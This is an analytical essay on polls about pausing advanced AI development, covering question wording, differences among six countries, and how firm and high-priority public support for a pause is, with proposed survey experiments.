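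Proposals can be unpopular when they would stop much more than powerful AI. In 2024 Public First asked British adults whether various AI policies were good or bad ideas. Majorities supported several of them, including clear labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for AI companies. Banning new research into AI was the only policy that more people considered a bad idea than a good one. Such a ban would presumably cover medical and academic research as well as the most powerful models, so this result doesn't mean that the British public opposed a narrower pause.

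The word "ban" may also have put people off. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans thought the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. The two mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. "Pause" is a mild word for stopping the development of more powerful AI, and Public First would probably have found less support if it had called the same policy a ban.

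### Risks, benefits and the cost of falling behind

Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute suggests that mentioning benefits, as Public First did, does not always make a pause less popular. Its respondents considered long lists of benefits and risks before they reached the question about a pause. Although 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, 64% still supported a pause.

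When a pollster asks only about a pause, people can support it and still believe in AI's benefits. Public First's question put the benefits in the other answer, so people who chose a pause had to reject the statement about them. The effect of naming benefits probably depends on where in the question they appear.

Mentioning a specific drawback of pausing can reduce support further. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Americans were split on Public First's separate question about falling behind.

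Public First's 2024 question offered a choice between the technological frontier and responsible development. It mentioned a drawback only for the cautious answer, which was that countries such as China might take the lead. The cautious answer led by 4 points, and opinion was similarly divided across political parties and demographic groups. The 2026 question was more balanced because each statement gave the main attraction of its own answer.

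If the 2026 pause statement said that AI is already good enough, agreeing with it meant accepting both a judgement about today's AI and a policy for the future. Someone who finds current chatbots unreliable, and fears more powerful systems for that reason, might have rejected the statement. The phrase may also have attracted people who worry little about risk, so it is unclear whether it raised or lowered support overall.

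### Middle answers and "don't know"

Schuman and Presser also compared questions with and without a middle answer. When they offered one, the share of people choosing it usually rose by 10 to 20 points, while the balance between the two sides often changed little. Many people evidently hold a middle view but don't volunteer it.

Two recent American polls fit this finding. AP-NORC included "about the right" pace in the wording of its question, and 27% chose it. About a week later, YouGov and The Economist asked only whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and 21% chose "about the right pace" from the list of answers. Some of the gap may be because YouGov interviewed registered voters, while AP-NORC interviewed all adults.

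CBS and Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an answer, and it was the most popular choice in both polls. Neither Verasight nor Public First offered a slower pace, which helps explain why both found much more support for a pause than CBS and Quinnipiac found for stopping. That difference in options can't explain the gap between Verasight and Public First.

Hendrix also reports that 4% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. The main estimate of how people who wanted a slowdown would have answered Public First assumes 5%, and using 4% instead hardly changes the estimate.

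Unlike a middle answer, a "don't know" option gives people without an opinion a way to avoid inventing one. Respondents in both the Verasight and Public First polls could decline to take a side, and similar shares did so. Among those who took a side, 80% of Verasight's respondents and 61% of Public First's American sample favoured a pause. The gap is still 19 points, so differences in the undecided share explain almost none of it.

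### What the comparison cannot separate

The three pollsters that found about two-thirds support each asked about a single proposal and gave the pause an end condition. Public First apparently did neither, so comparing its result with theirs cannot show how much each feature contributed. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that offering an alternative matters more than the end condition, since only 21% chose its ban over mandatory standards even though the ban had an end condition.

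The samples differ too. Data for Progress interviewed likely voters, who are usually older and more interested in politics than other adults. Bryson Gillette's respondents had spent much of the survey thinking about advanced AI before giving an opinion on a pause, while Verasight's may not have. Some sponsors also want a particular result, but this doesn't fully explain the differences, because Verasight paid for its own poll and found slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute did.

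The same voters answered both questions in each of the AI Policy Institute's comparisons, so the comparisons avoid differences in date and sample. But voters may have remembered their earlier answers, and someone who had just chosen mandatory standards over no regulation might have chosen them again over a ban partly to be consistent.

All of these comparisons are from the United States, and the effect could easily be larger or smaller in countries where fewer people expect their own companies to lead in AI. Adding 19 points to the French or British result would therefore not show that two-thirds of people there would support a conditional pause.

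Public First's 48% is the better guide to how many Americans prefer a pause to continuing AI development for the sake of its benefits, while the figure of about two-thirds better indicates how many would accept a temporary pause with a stated end if a government proposed one, at least before opponents had made their case.

### An experiment to measure each effect

A pollster could measure these effects with a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents in the same survey to different versions of a question. The groups then answer on the same dates and differ only by chance in age, politics and other characteristics.

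The simplest experiment would give 1,000 people Verasight's exact question and another 1,000 Public First's. The margin of error for the gap between the two results would be about 4.4 points. If the gap was again about 19 points, the wording would be enough to explain it. If it was 10 points, the other 9 would probably come from the dates, the samples or the earlier questions in each survey.

To find out which words affect the answers, the pollster would need to run a factorial experiment, which varies each part of the question independently. The last column of the table shows the likely effect of the second version on support for a pause.

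| Part of the question | First version | Second version | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Support or oppose a pause | Choose between a pause and continuing | Lower |
| End condition | None | Until stronger regulations exist | Higher |
| Experts | Not mentioned | Some experts propose a pause | Slightly higher |
| Type of AI | More powerful than today's | Able to outperform humans at most tasks | Higher |
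| Reasons | None | One risk and one benefit | Lower, mainly when continuing is an answer |
| Middle answer | None | Slow down under stricter rules | Much lower |

Six parts with two versions each make 64 (2⁶) different questions, but the pollster would not need a large group for each one. Half of all respondents would see an end condition and half would not, with the other five parts mixed evenly within both halves. Comparing the two halves would isolate the average effect of the condition, and the same respondents could be regrouped to measure the effect of each of the other parts.

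With 4,000 respondents, each half would contain 2,000 people. The margin of error for an effect would be

1.96 × √(0.25/2,000 + 0.25/2,000),

or 3.1 points, and a design effect of 1.5 would raise it to 3.8. That is precise enough to detect the 8-point effect that Bryson Gillette's results suggest for the type of AI, but the effect of mentioning experts might be too small to measure.

Some effects may also depend on each other. For example, naming benefits may matter more when continuing is one of the answers. Testing this would require comparing four groups of 1,000, which doubles the margin of error to 6.2 points. Public First interviewed more than 12,000 people across six countries in September 2026. With a sample that large, the margin would be 1.8 points for a single effect and 3.6 for a combination, when the effects are averaged across the six countries. Within one country of 2,000 respondents,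 the margin for a single effect would be 4.4 points, so only large differences between countries would be detectable.

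## Why the six countries answer alike or differently

Support for a pause varied by only 5.7 points across the six countries, which is surprising because other pollsters have found much larger differences between these countries. Almost the same share of American and French respondents chose a pause (48% and 48.3%), although people in the US, Britain and Canada are usually more worried about AI than people in France, Germany and Spain.

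### What other pollsters found

YouGov surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025, including all six in the Public First poll. In the four English-speaking countries, 25% to 28% thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and 31% to 36% thought the opposite. A later YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues gives each country's result.

The table shows those 2025 figures beside results from the 2026 AI Monitor. In March and April, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries and asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, made them excited, and had more benefits than drawbacks.

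| Country | Benefits outweigh risks, 2025 | Risks outweigh benefits, 2025 | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 36% | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| Britain | 28% | 31% | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| Canada | 28% | 31% | 67% | 26% | 34% |
| France | 31% | 27% | 49% | 33% | 38% |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Spain | 49% | 18% | 52% | 47% | 54% |

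Nervousness about AI was higher in all three English-speaking countries than in the other three. It was 10 points higher in Britain, the least nervous English-speaking country, than in Spain, the most nervous of the others. But when Ipsos asked about benefits and drawbacks, all the countries except Spain were within 4 points of each other. A nervous person may also like AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a summary of the survey, notes that the same people often feel both nervous and excited.

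The pollster Mandate found a similar divide when it asked nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries about AI. According to the online magazine Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

Canada was not in that survey, and its answers do not always match those of the other English-speaking countries. English and colleagues report that when YouGov asked about AI's effect on society, the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones was −23 points in both Britain and the US but only −2 in Canada. It was −13 in France, −5 in Germany and +20 in Spain. The French were also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy. French opinion is therefore closer to American opinion than a simple contrast between English speakers and Europeans suggests.

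The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries also complicates the contrast. It found that about half of adults in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. Of these five countries, only the US was in the Public First poll.

Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). More people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

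Gallup's results from 37 countries were more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 countries. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. However, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

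The results of the Public First poll are similar partly because all six countries are rich and Western. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that fear of job losses is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. In the Ipsos survey, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks ranged from 34% in Canada to 85% in China, and the six countries covered less than half of that range.

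### How the countries compare on continuing and on a pause

Support for continuing fits the other surveys fairly well. It was 31% in the United States, at or near the lowest of the six countries, and 33.4% in France. In the Ipsos survey, the two countries tied on excitement and benefits.

Spain is the most likely country to have had the highest share in favor of continuing, followed by Germany. Spaniards are much more enthusiastic about AI than Germans. They are also more decided, which fits because the country with the highest share had relatively few undecided people. When Ipsos asked about benefits and drawbacks, 13% of Spaniards neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 19% of Germans. Britain and Canada are less likely because people there were less excited than Germans.

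The results on a pause fit the other surveys less well. Americans were 15 points more likely than the French to be nervous about AI products, but no more likely to choose a pause. The highest and lowest shares for a pause were both in the other four countries. If Canada or Britain had the highest and Germany or Spain the lowest, the order would partly follow the usual divide, but the differences would still be small.

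### How large differences in worry become small differences in policy

A difference in worry between two countries should produce a smaller difference in support for a pause, because some worried people reject a pause and some unworried people choose one. Молотов reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Suppose that everywhere 60% of those people chose a pause, as did 30% of everyone else. Support for a pause would then be

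0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 30% = 46.5%

in the least worried country, and 49.5% in the most worried one. A 10-point difference in worry would shrink to 3 points. The 60% and 30% are invented for illustration, but they give a figure of about 49% for the US, close to the real result.

This could explain much of the puzzle, but it does not fully explain the tie between the US and France. If nervousness had the same effect, the 15-point difference in nervousness would put Americans 4.5 points ahead in support for a pause. The margin of error for comparing the two countries is about 3 points, so sampling error alone probably does not explain the absence of that lead. Something else may have raised the French share or lowered the American one, or general nervousness may be less closely related to wanting a pause than it is in the example.

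People who like AI can also want governments to restrain it. YouGov asked whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for companies to develop it freely. English and colleagues report that 78% of Britons, 73% of Spaniards, 71% of Americans and 59% of Germans chose regulation. Spain was the most positive of the six countries about AI, yet Spaniards were slightly more likely than Americans to put regulation first. This is good evidence that how positive a country is about AI is a poor guide to the policies its people want.

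### Enthusiasm or indecision

Support for continuing varied by 9.2 points across the six countries, more than support for a pause did. Countries could differ because some publics are more enthusiastic about AI, or because some have more undecided people.

Both seem to matter. Differences in the undecided share must account for at least 3.5 points of the gap (9.2 − 5.7), or 38%, and would account for all of it if the two countries had equal support for a pause.

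Indecision mattered less in the Ipsos survey. Agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks was 20 points higher in Spain than in Canada, and disagreement was 16 points lower. Only 4 of the 20 points came from people who neither agreed nor disagreed. A question about pausing development may be harder to answer than one about benefits, which would let the share of people with no answer vary more between countries.

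People in some countries might also have a general habit of answering "don't know". Social Europe interprets the Mandate survey this way, arguing that much of continental Europe has not yet made up its mind about AI. When Mandate asked about AI's merits, 44% of French and 41% of German respondents were neutral or said they did not know.

But the Public First poll found the reverse for France, where 18.3% were undecided compared with 21% in the US. German indecision also depends on the question. When YouGov asked about AI's effect on democracy, only 15% of people in Germany were not sure, the lowest share in the nine countries, compared with 32% in Denmark. A fixed national habit is therefore an unconvincing explanation, at least for France and Germany. Some of Mandate's undecided group may also have held a settled view that AI is neither good nor bad, rather than no opinion.

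### Trust in governments and companies

Ipsos calls the US an outlier because Americans are very nervous about AI and have little trust in government regulation of it. It suggests that the Trump administration's policy of not regulating AI has left people uncertain. That is some evidence of a link between trust and worry, but not between trust and support for a pause. Distrust could raise support, because people who doubt that the government will regulate AI may want companies to stop altogether, or lower it, because they may not trust the government to run a pause. The tie between the US and France gives no sign that either effect is much stronger.

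Trust in companies fits the results better. When Ipsos asked whether people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, France came last of all 32 countries at 26%, compared with 27% in Canada, 34% in the US, 37% in Britain, 42% in Germany and 50% in Spain. Distrust of companies could explain why the French, who are less nervous than Americans, were just as likely to choose a pause. But Ipsos asked dozens of questions, and it is easy to find one that fits a result after seeing it. Protecting personal data is also different from developing powerful AI safely, so this explanation is a conjecture.

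### European rules

People in France, Germany and Spain live under the EU's AI Act, which may reassure them that someone is already controlling the technology. Answers to the regulation question weakly support this idea. In Britain, Australia and the US, an average of 75% put regulation first, compared with 62% in Spain, Germany and Romania.

In both sets of results, the countries outside the EU are also the English-speaking ones, apart from French-speaking Canadians in the Public First poll. Neither set of results can therefore separate the effect of EU law from that of language, news media or anything else the English-speaking countries share.

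Ireland is a useful test of whether EU law explains the calmer mood on the continent, because it is an English-speaking country inside the EU. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of Irish people were nervous about AI products, almost the same as in Britain and the US and well above France, Germany and Spain. However, 43% were excited about AI, far more than in Britain. Ireland is only one country, but its level of nervousness counts against the EU law explanation.

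### AI companies at home

Most leading Western AI companies are American, and this could affect opinion in opposite ways. Americans have more to lose economically from a pause, but they also see more of the industry's downsides. Social Europe reports that 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries was a third to a half as large. It also argues that Europe has not yet had the wave of job losses that people blame on AI.

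The evidence on data centres is good, but it does not explain why Britain and Canada resemble the US. Canadians were the most nervous of the six publics, although few of the best-known AI companies are Canadian. Expectations about jobs do not correspond to the presence of AI companies either. In YouGov's nine-country survey, Britons and Australians were the most likely to think AI would destroy more jobs than it created, at 66% each.

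Having AI companies at home may matter more when pollsters mention competition. The British and Canadians were more willing to accept falling behind than Americans and the French, who were split. This could be because Americans wanted to protect a lead and the French hoped to catch up, but that doesn't explain the British answers, since Google DeepMind is based in London. Public First did not mention competition in the pause question, so this can at best partly explain those results.

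### American party politics

Trump voters may have lowered the American share who chose a pause, since they were 14 points less likely than Harris voters to do so. Assuming each group made up about 29% of the sample, the national share would have been about 52% if Trump voters had answered like Harris voters. That is higher than the actual share in any of the six countries. Party differences were smaller in France.

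Mandate also found that the link between politics and opinions of AI varies by country. According to Social Europe, up to 57% of progressive voters in the US and UK thought AI was harmful, while most comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain gave positive or neutral answers.

Party loyalty has more direct evidence behind it than the other explanations because that evidence comes from answers to the pause question itself. It could account for about 4 points, most of the missing American lead over France. That is probably the most it could explain, since Trump voters may differ from Harris voters for other reasons, such as views on business regulation.

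### The September news

Respondents in all six countries answered the Public First poll after the same run of warnings about AI, and most of the other surveys came earlier. If the warnings alarmed previously calm Europeans more than already worried Americans, they would have made the countries' answers more alike.

American opinion on the pace of AI barely changed between February and late September, which fits this account. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in a week of such warnings, describes rising concern in Britain. But no pollster has published answers to the same question asked in all six countries before and after the warnings, so the warnings' effect on the differences between countries is conjecture.

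There is better evidence that opinion was already converging. Between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys, the share of people excited about AI products fell by 8 points in Germany and Britain, 7 in France, and 5 in the US and Canada, but rose by 2 in Spain. Germany's lead over the US shrank from about 7 points to 4, and France's disappeared. But over a longer period, from 2022 to 2025, Stanford HAI found that the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. National opinion can evidently move by more than 5.7 points within a few years, so YouGov's August 2025 figures may overstate the differences that remained in September 2026.

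### How "pause" translates

Translation could have created or hidden differences between the countries. For "pause," a French questionnaire could use *mettre en pause*, which suggests a short break, or *suspendre*, which sounds more official. "Good enough" is harder to translate, because in English it can mean either that AI is already useful or that it has gone far enough, and a translator has to choose between those meanings.

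Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question may be clear and relevant in one country but confuse people in another, partly because experience of AI varies. This was a serious difficulty for Gallup, which is asking about AI in more than 140 countries. It should be a smaller one in six rich countries where most people have heard of chatbots.

Rewording questions in English has moved results by 10 points or more, so a translation effect of a few points is quite possible. Nobody has measured one for this question. A pollster could measure it in Canada by randomly giving bilingual people either the English or the French version. Any difference beyond chance would come from the language, since the two groups would otherwise be alike.

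### Why six countries are too few

Even complete results for all six countries could not show which explanation is right. A researcher might rank the countries by support for a pause and by some possible cause, such as nervousness, and compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* is the number of countries. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. With six countries it must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test, which means that the two orders must be almost the same.

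That standard is very demanding. The Ipsos and YouGov surveys would not meet it, even though both show English speakers as more negative. The six countries' ranking by nervousness in the Ipsos survey has a correlation of only about 0.7 with their ranking by the balance of risks over benefits in YouGov's.

Testing several explanations increases the risk of a false positive. If a researcher tested six unrelated causes that had no real effect, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would appear statistically significant at the 5% level.

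More countries would help with both problems. With 15, as in Public First's survey of June 2026, a correlation of about 0.52 would be enough. The choice of countries matters as much as the number. Adding Ireland would help separate the effects of language from those of EU law, and adding Japan or South Korea would show whether people in rich countries outside the West give similar answers.

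## How firm the support for a pause is

Many Americans who feared AI in the September 2026 survey did not choose a pause, and an earlier poll suggests few voters treat AI as a priority. Such support could weaken once opponents argue against a pause, or grow after a serious accident.

### American answers on AI destroying humanity

Public First asked Americans how great a risk they saw of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in Common Dreams' headline. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% presumably did not know or gave some other answer.

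Seventy percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. About the same share of each group was almost certain of disaster, so the gap comes from people who saw a risk but were less sure of disaster.

Public First also asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half of Americans thought those leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, roughly one in eight Americans or more saw that risk without calling the leaders sincere, so their fear probably does not depend on trusting the industry.

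In the US, 48% chose a pause and 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but the published totals don't show how many people gave both answers. The figure must be between 11% (48 + 63 − 100) and 48% of Americans. Among those who saw at least a moderate risk, the share choosing a pause could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 76%. That share is surely well above the minimum, because people who fear AI have more reason to want it stopped.

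The 15-point gap between 63% and 48% does not by itself show that many Americans feared extinction and still wanted development to continue. Undecided people made up 21% of the sample, so the whole gap could consist of worried people who were undecided, although that is unlikely.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Some people may use "moderate" for a risk they consider quite improbable. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier research on Americans' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so estimates varied widely. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could reasonably call it either moderate or very small. The September question also apparently gave no date, and a person who expects the danger in 200 years has little reason to stop development now.

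People also use words like "likely" loosely when pollsters ask about the end of the world. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of god and 25% of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expected aliens to kill everyone seriously enough to affect their plans. The 63% is good evidence of widespread unease, but it does not mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

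A low probability explains only part of the gap, though, because many advocates of a pause think a 5% chance of disaster is already too high. Other people may have accepted the danger but doubted that a pause at home would work, because they expected China or a secretive company to carry on. In France the lead for the cautious answer was much smaller when the question mentioned falling behind, which fits this explanation.

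Or they may have preferred another remedy. American voters chose mandatory safety standards over a temporary ban by three to one in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, and more respondents chose "slow down" than "stop" in both American polls that offered the two. This preference probably explains the largest part of the gap in the United States, since the evidence for it is more direct than for any other explanation.

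Public First could test the first explanation with its existing data. If low probabilities explain the gap, support for a pause should be much higher among people who were almost certain of the risk than among those who called it moderate. If worried people doubted that a pause would work, or preferred safety rules, the difference could be much smaller. The American sample had about 350 people in the almost certain group and 540 in the moderate group. The margin of error for the difference between them would be about 6.7 points, or 8.2 with a design effect of 1.5, so a 10-point difference would be detectable.

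Support might even be lower at the top of the scale, if some people who are almost certain of disaster think it is too late to prevent it. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require new questions.

| Possible reason | What to ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk seems small or distant | The percentage chance of AI destroying humanity, and by what year | Most people who call the risk moderate give a low figure or a late date |
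| A pause seems unworkable | Support for a pause that every leading country joined and inspectors could verify | Worried people who had rejected a pause now accept it |
| Another remedy seems better | The same choice, with mandatory safety rules as a third answer | Worried people who had rejected a pause choose the rules |

### How high a priority AI is

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

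These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. About 4% of voters named AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding in the published figures makes these estimates imprecise, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether voters gave it priority. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely. They were presumably worried about something more immediate, such as jobs or data centres.

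A Fox News poll published in the same week asked a different kind of question, so its higher figures don't necessarily contradict this. Balara reports that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. Fox News asked voters to rate one issue, and a voter can call many issues urgent, whereas The Argument let voters name only two. If The Argument's list had 20 issues, the average issue would have received 10%, so 6% would be below average but not negligible.

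The difference matters for a pause because few politicians lose elections over an issue that voters consider important but rank below others. But a company that opposes a pause has a strong reason to make it a top priority.

The Argument also conducted its poll more than three months before the September warnings, and AI has probably become more important to voters since. By early October, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. But this is evidence of concern about electricity bills and land at least as much as about losing control of AI.

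### American opinion since 2023

Worry about AI in the United States has fallen and risen again within three years. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults in November, and 43% were concerned. A year later, a survey of 1,110 adults asked the question in nearly the same words and found 36%, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Sampling error is unlikely to explain the last drop, since the margin of error for a difference between samples of those sizes is 3.6 points.

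"Concerned" is ambiguous. A person may be concerned about extinction because it seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. The trend is more useful than any single figure, since the ambiguity was present each time the question was asked.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on polling with Bentley University, found a similar dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, that share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In the same age group, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in the last year.

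The American lead for a pause is too large to be sampling error, but a change in opinion could remove it. Gallup's figure for harm fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. If support for a pause fell by as much and those people became undecided, a pause would still lead by 39% to 31%. If they all switched to continuing, it would trail by 39% to 40%.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged, which the national figures don't show. In 2023 they were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had reached 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Opinions that people connect with their political side tend to be harder to change. Liberal support for restricting AI may therefore be firmer than it was, but conservatives may be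 more open to the argument that a pause is a left-wing idea.

### Asking the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, which makes it possible to count how many changed their minds. Most polls interview different people each time, so they can't measure this. The overall shares changed little on most questions. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant.

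Opinion about a concrete proposal moved much faster. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and comparing each person's two answers gives almost the same increase. This is the best evidence that American views on AI policy can change quickly even when general views of the technology do not. A pause on powerful AI is also a concrete proposal, though a nearby data centre is much easier to picture.

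Annenberg measured how consistent individuals were by correlating their two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second, and 0 would mean that it did not help predict it. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. It was 0.66 for how often people used AI, so people's opinions about AI's expected effect were almost as consistent as their reports of how often they used it.

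A rough calculation shows what this level of consistency would mean for a pause. If a share *p* of people give an answer both times, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is *r*, the chance that someone who gave it once will give it again is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 48% and *r* at 0.6, that comes to 79%. About a fifth of the people who chose a pause would give a different answer four months later, but an equal number of new supporters would replace them, so the total would look steady. The 0.6 comes from other questions, though, and a person's choice between two statements could easily be less stable than a rating on a five-point scale.

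### British opinion and the September warnings

YouGov found Britons increasingly worried about AI's impact during a week of warnings about its risks. In December 2025, 75% of the 1,287 UK adults YouGov interviewed were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Only 29% were very concerned, so there was more room for fears to grow among people who were already concerned than to spread to others.

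British fears also rose after an earlier burst of publicity. The share of Britons who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction was only 5% in 2016, but it grew by 10 points between February 2022 and 2023, according to YouGov (2023). During that time, ChatGPT became famous and senior AI researchers signed a statement comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Even so, Rethink Priorities puts the 2023 figure at about 17% for AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war.

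News coverage does not always change what people think about first. Extinction was front-page news when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit in November 2023. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 18% of Britons thought first of human survival when the subject of AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. Both figures were almost unchanged from YouGov's previous survey. Something similar may have happened in 2026, since YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published after the September warnings, lists privacy and trust as the main worries.

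Disappointment may also have contributed to the longer decline in British enthusiasm for AI. The share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in spring 2026, months before the September warnings. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) suggests that AI may have failed to live up to the hype. Only 35% of Britons felt that it had profoundly changed their daily lives. Support for a pause is less firm if it comes from disappointment rather than fear, because better products could remove the disappointment.

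### Whether the September result would repeat

Asking the same question again would be the obvious way to find out how much the September warnings affected the result, but neither Public First nor any other pollster appears to have published a repeat between October and early December 2026. Our World in Data notes that comparable polling on AI over long periods is rare.

The nearest substitutes are American poll questions about the speed of AI development. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast. AP-NORC found a lower share, 64%, at the end of September, probably because the pollsters used different samples and wording. The belief that AI was moving too fast therefore did not depend on the September news. Support for a pause may not have either, but answers about speed are only indirect evidence for that.

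A repeat survey would also need a fairly large sample to detect a modest change. Even with 2,000 Americans in each survey, the difference between the two results would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. A drop to 46% could therefore be sampling error, but a drop to 42% would suggest that some of the original support was a reaction to the news.

### Hearing about the benefits

FGS Global's *Radar Pulse* reports that 37% of respondents became more positive about AI after hearing about its practical benefits. The figure was 46% in the United States and 44% in Germany. FGS Global polled 7,052 people in seven countries, including every country in the September survey except Spain, and interviewed 39 senior figures from politics, business and academia.

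FGS Global is a communications consultancy, and it presents the research as a way for AI companies to influence the debate. A finding that the public is persuadable is good for its business. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but the study's design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. FGS Global does not mention a control group that answered the same questions without hearing about the benefits. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from hearing about the benefits, because some people answer differently the second time anyway and others notice what the pollster seems to want.

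Respondents also appear to have heard only the arguments against a pause. In a real campaign, advocates of a pause would respond by citing rogue AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Most respondents in Bryson Gillette's survey still supported a pause after considering both benefits and risks at length.

Someone can also become more positive about AI and still support a pause, since moving from very negative to fairly negative counts as becoming more positive. For the American lead to disappear, 8.5% of all adults, or about 18% of those who chose a pause, would have to switch to continuing. If 46% of pause supporters became more positive after hearing about the benefits, nearly four in ten of those who did would also have to switch. A good campaign might achieve this, but FGS Global's result is not evidence that one would.

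In the same research, FGS Global found that 63% of people put AI safety ahead of the global AI race. It concluded that arguments from geopolitical competition, the most common political argument against a pause, were not working. The firm had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this, since many of its potential clients use those arguments.

American politicians may have more influence than advertising, because the public does not yet clearly trust one party more on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job, according to Labow. Trump's handling of AI has been unpopular, with 67% disapproving. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said of the centre's spring survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". YouGov's later figures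 for liberals and conservatives suggest that some people have already taken a position.

### Whether a low priority makes an opinion insincere

People can sincerely hold an opinion on an issue without ranking that issue among their top two. Most people care strongly about safe drinking water, but few would name it to a pollster while they had it. Voters may also see little point in prioritizing an issue when they trust neither party to deal with it. So the 6% in The Argument's poll does not show that the 48% who chose a pause in September were careless or pretending.

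Some behaviour supports the view that people mean what they say about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a British study in which 42% of people deliberately limited their use of AI. They mostly gave privacy and security as their reasons, so the study is better evidence that people sincerely distrust AI than that they sincerely fear extinction.

The defence works less well for the answers about extinction. If the voters who called extinction likely really expected AI to kill their families, it would be very strange for 25 of every 27 of them to put two other issues first. More likely, they meant that extinction was a serious possibility in the distant future. Voters can want a pause without expecting extinction, so that preference can be sincere even if the answers about extinction are exaggerated.

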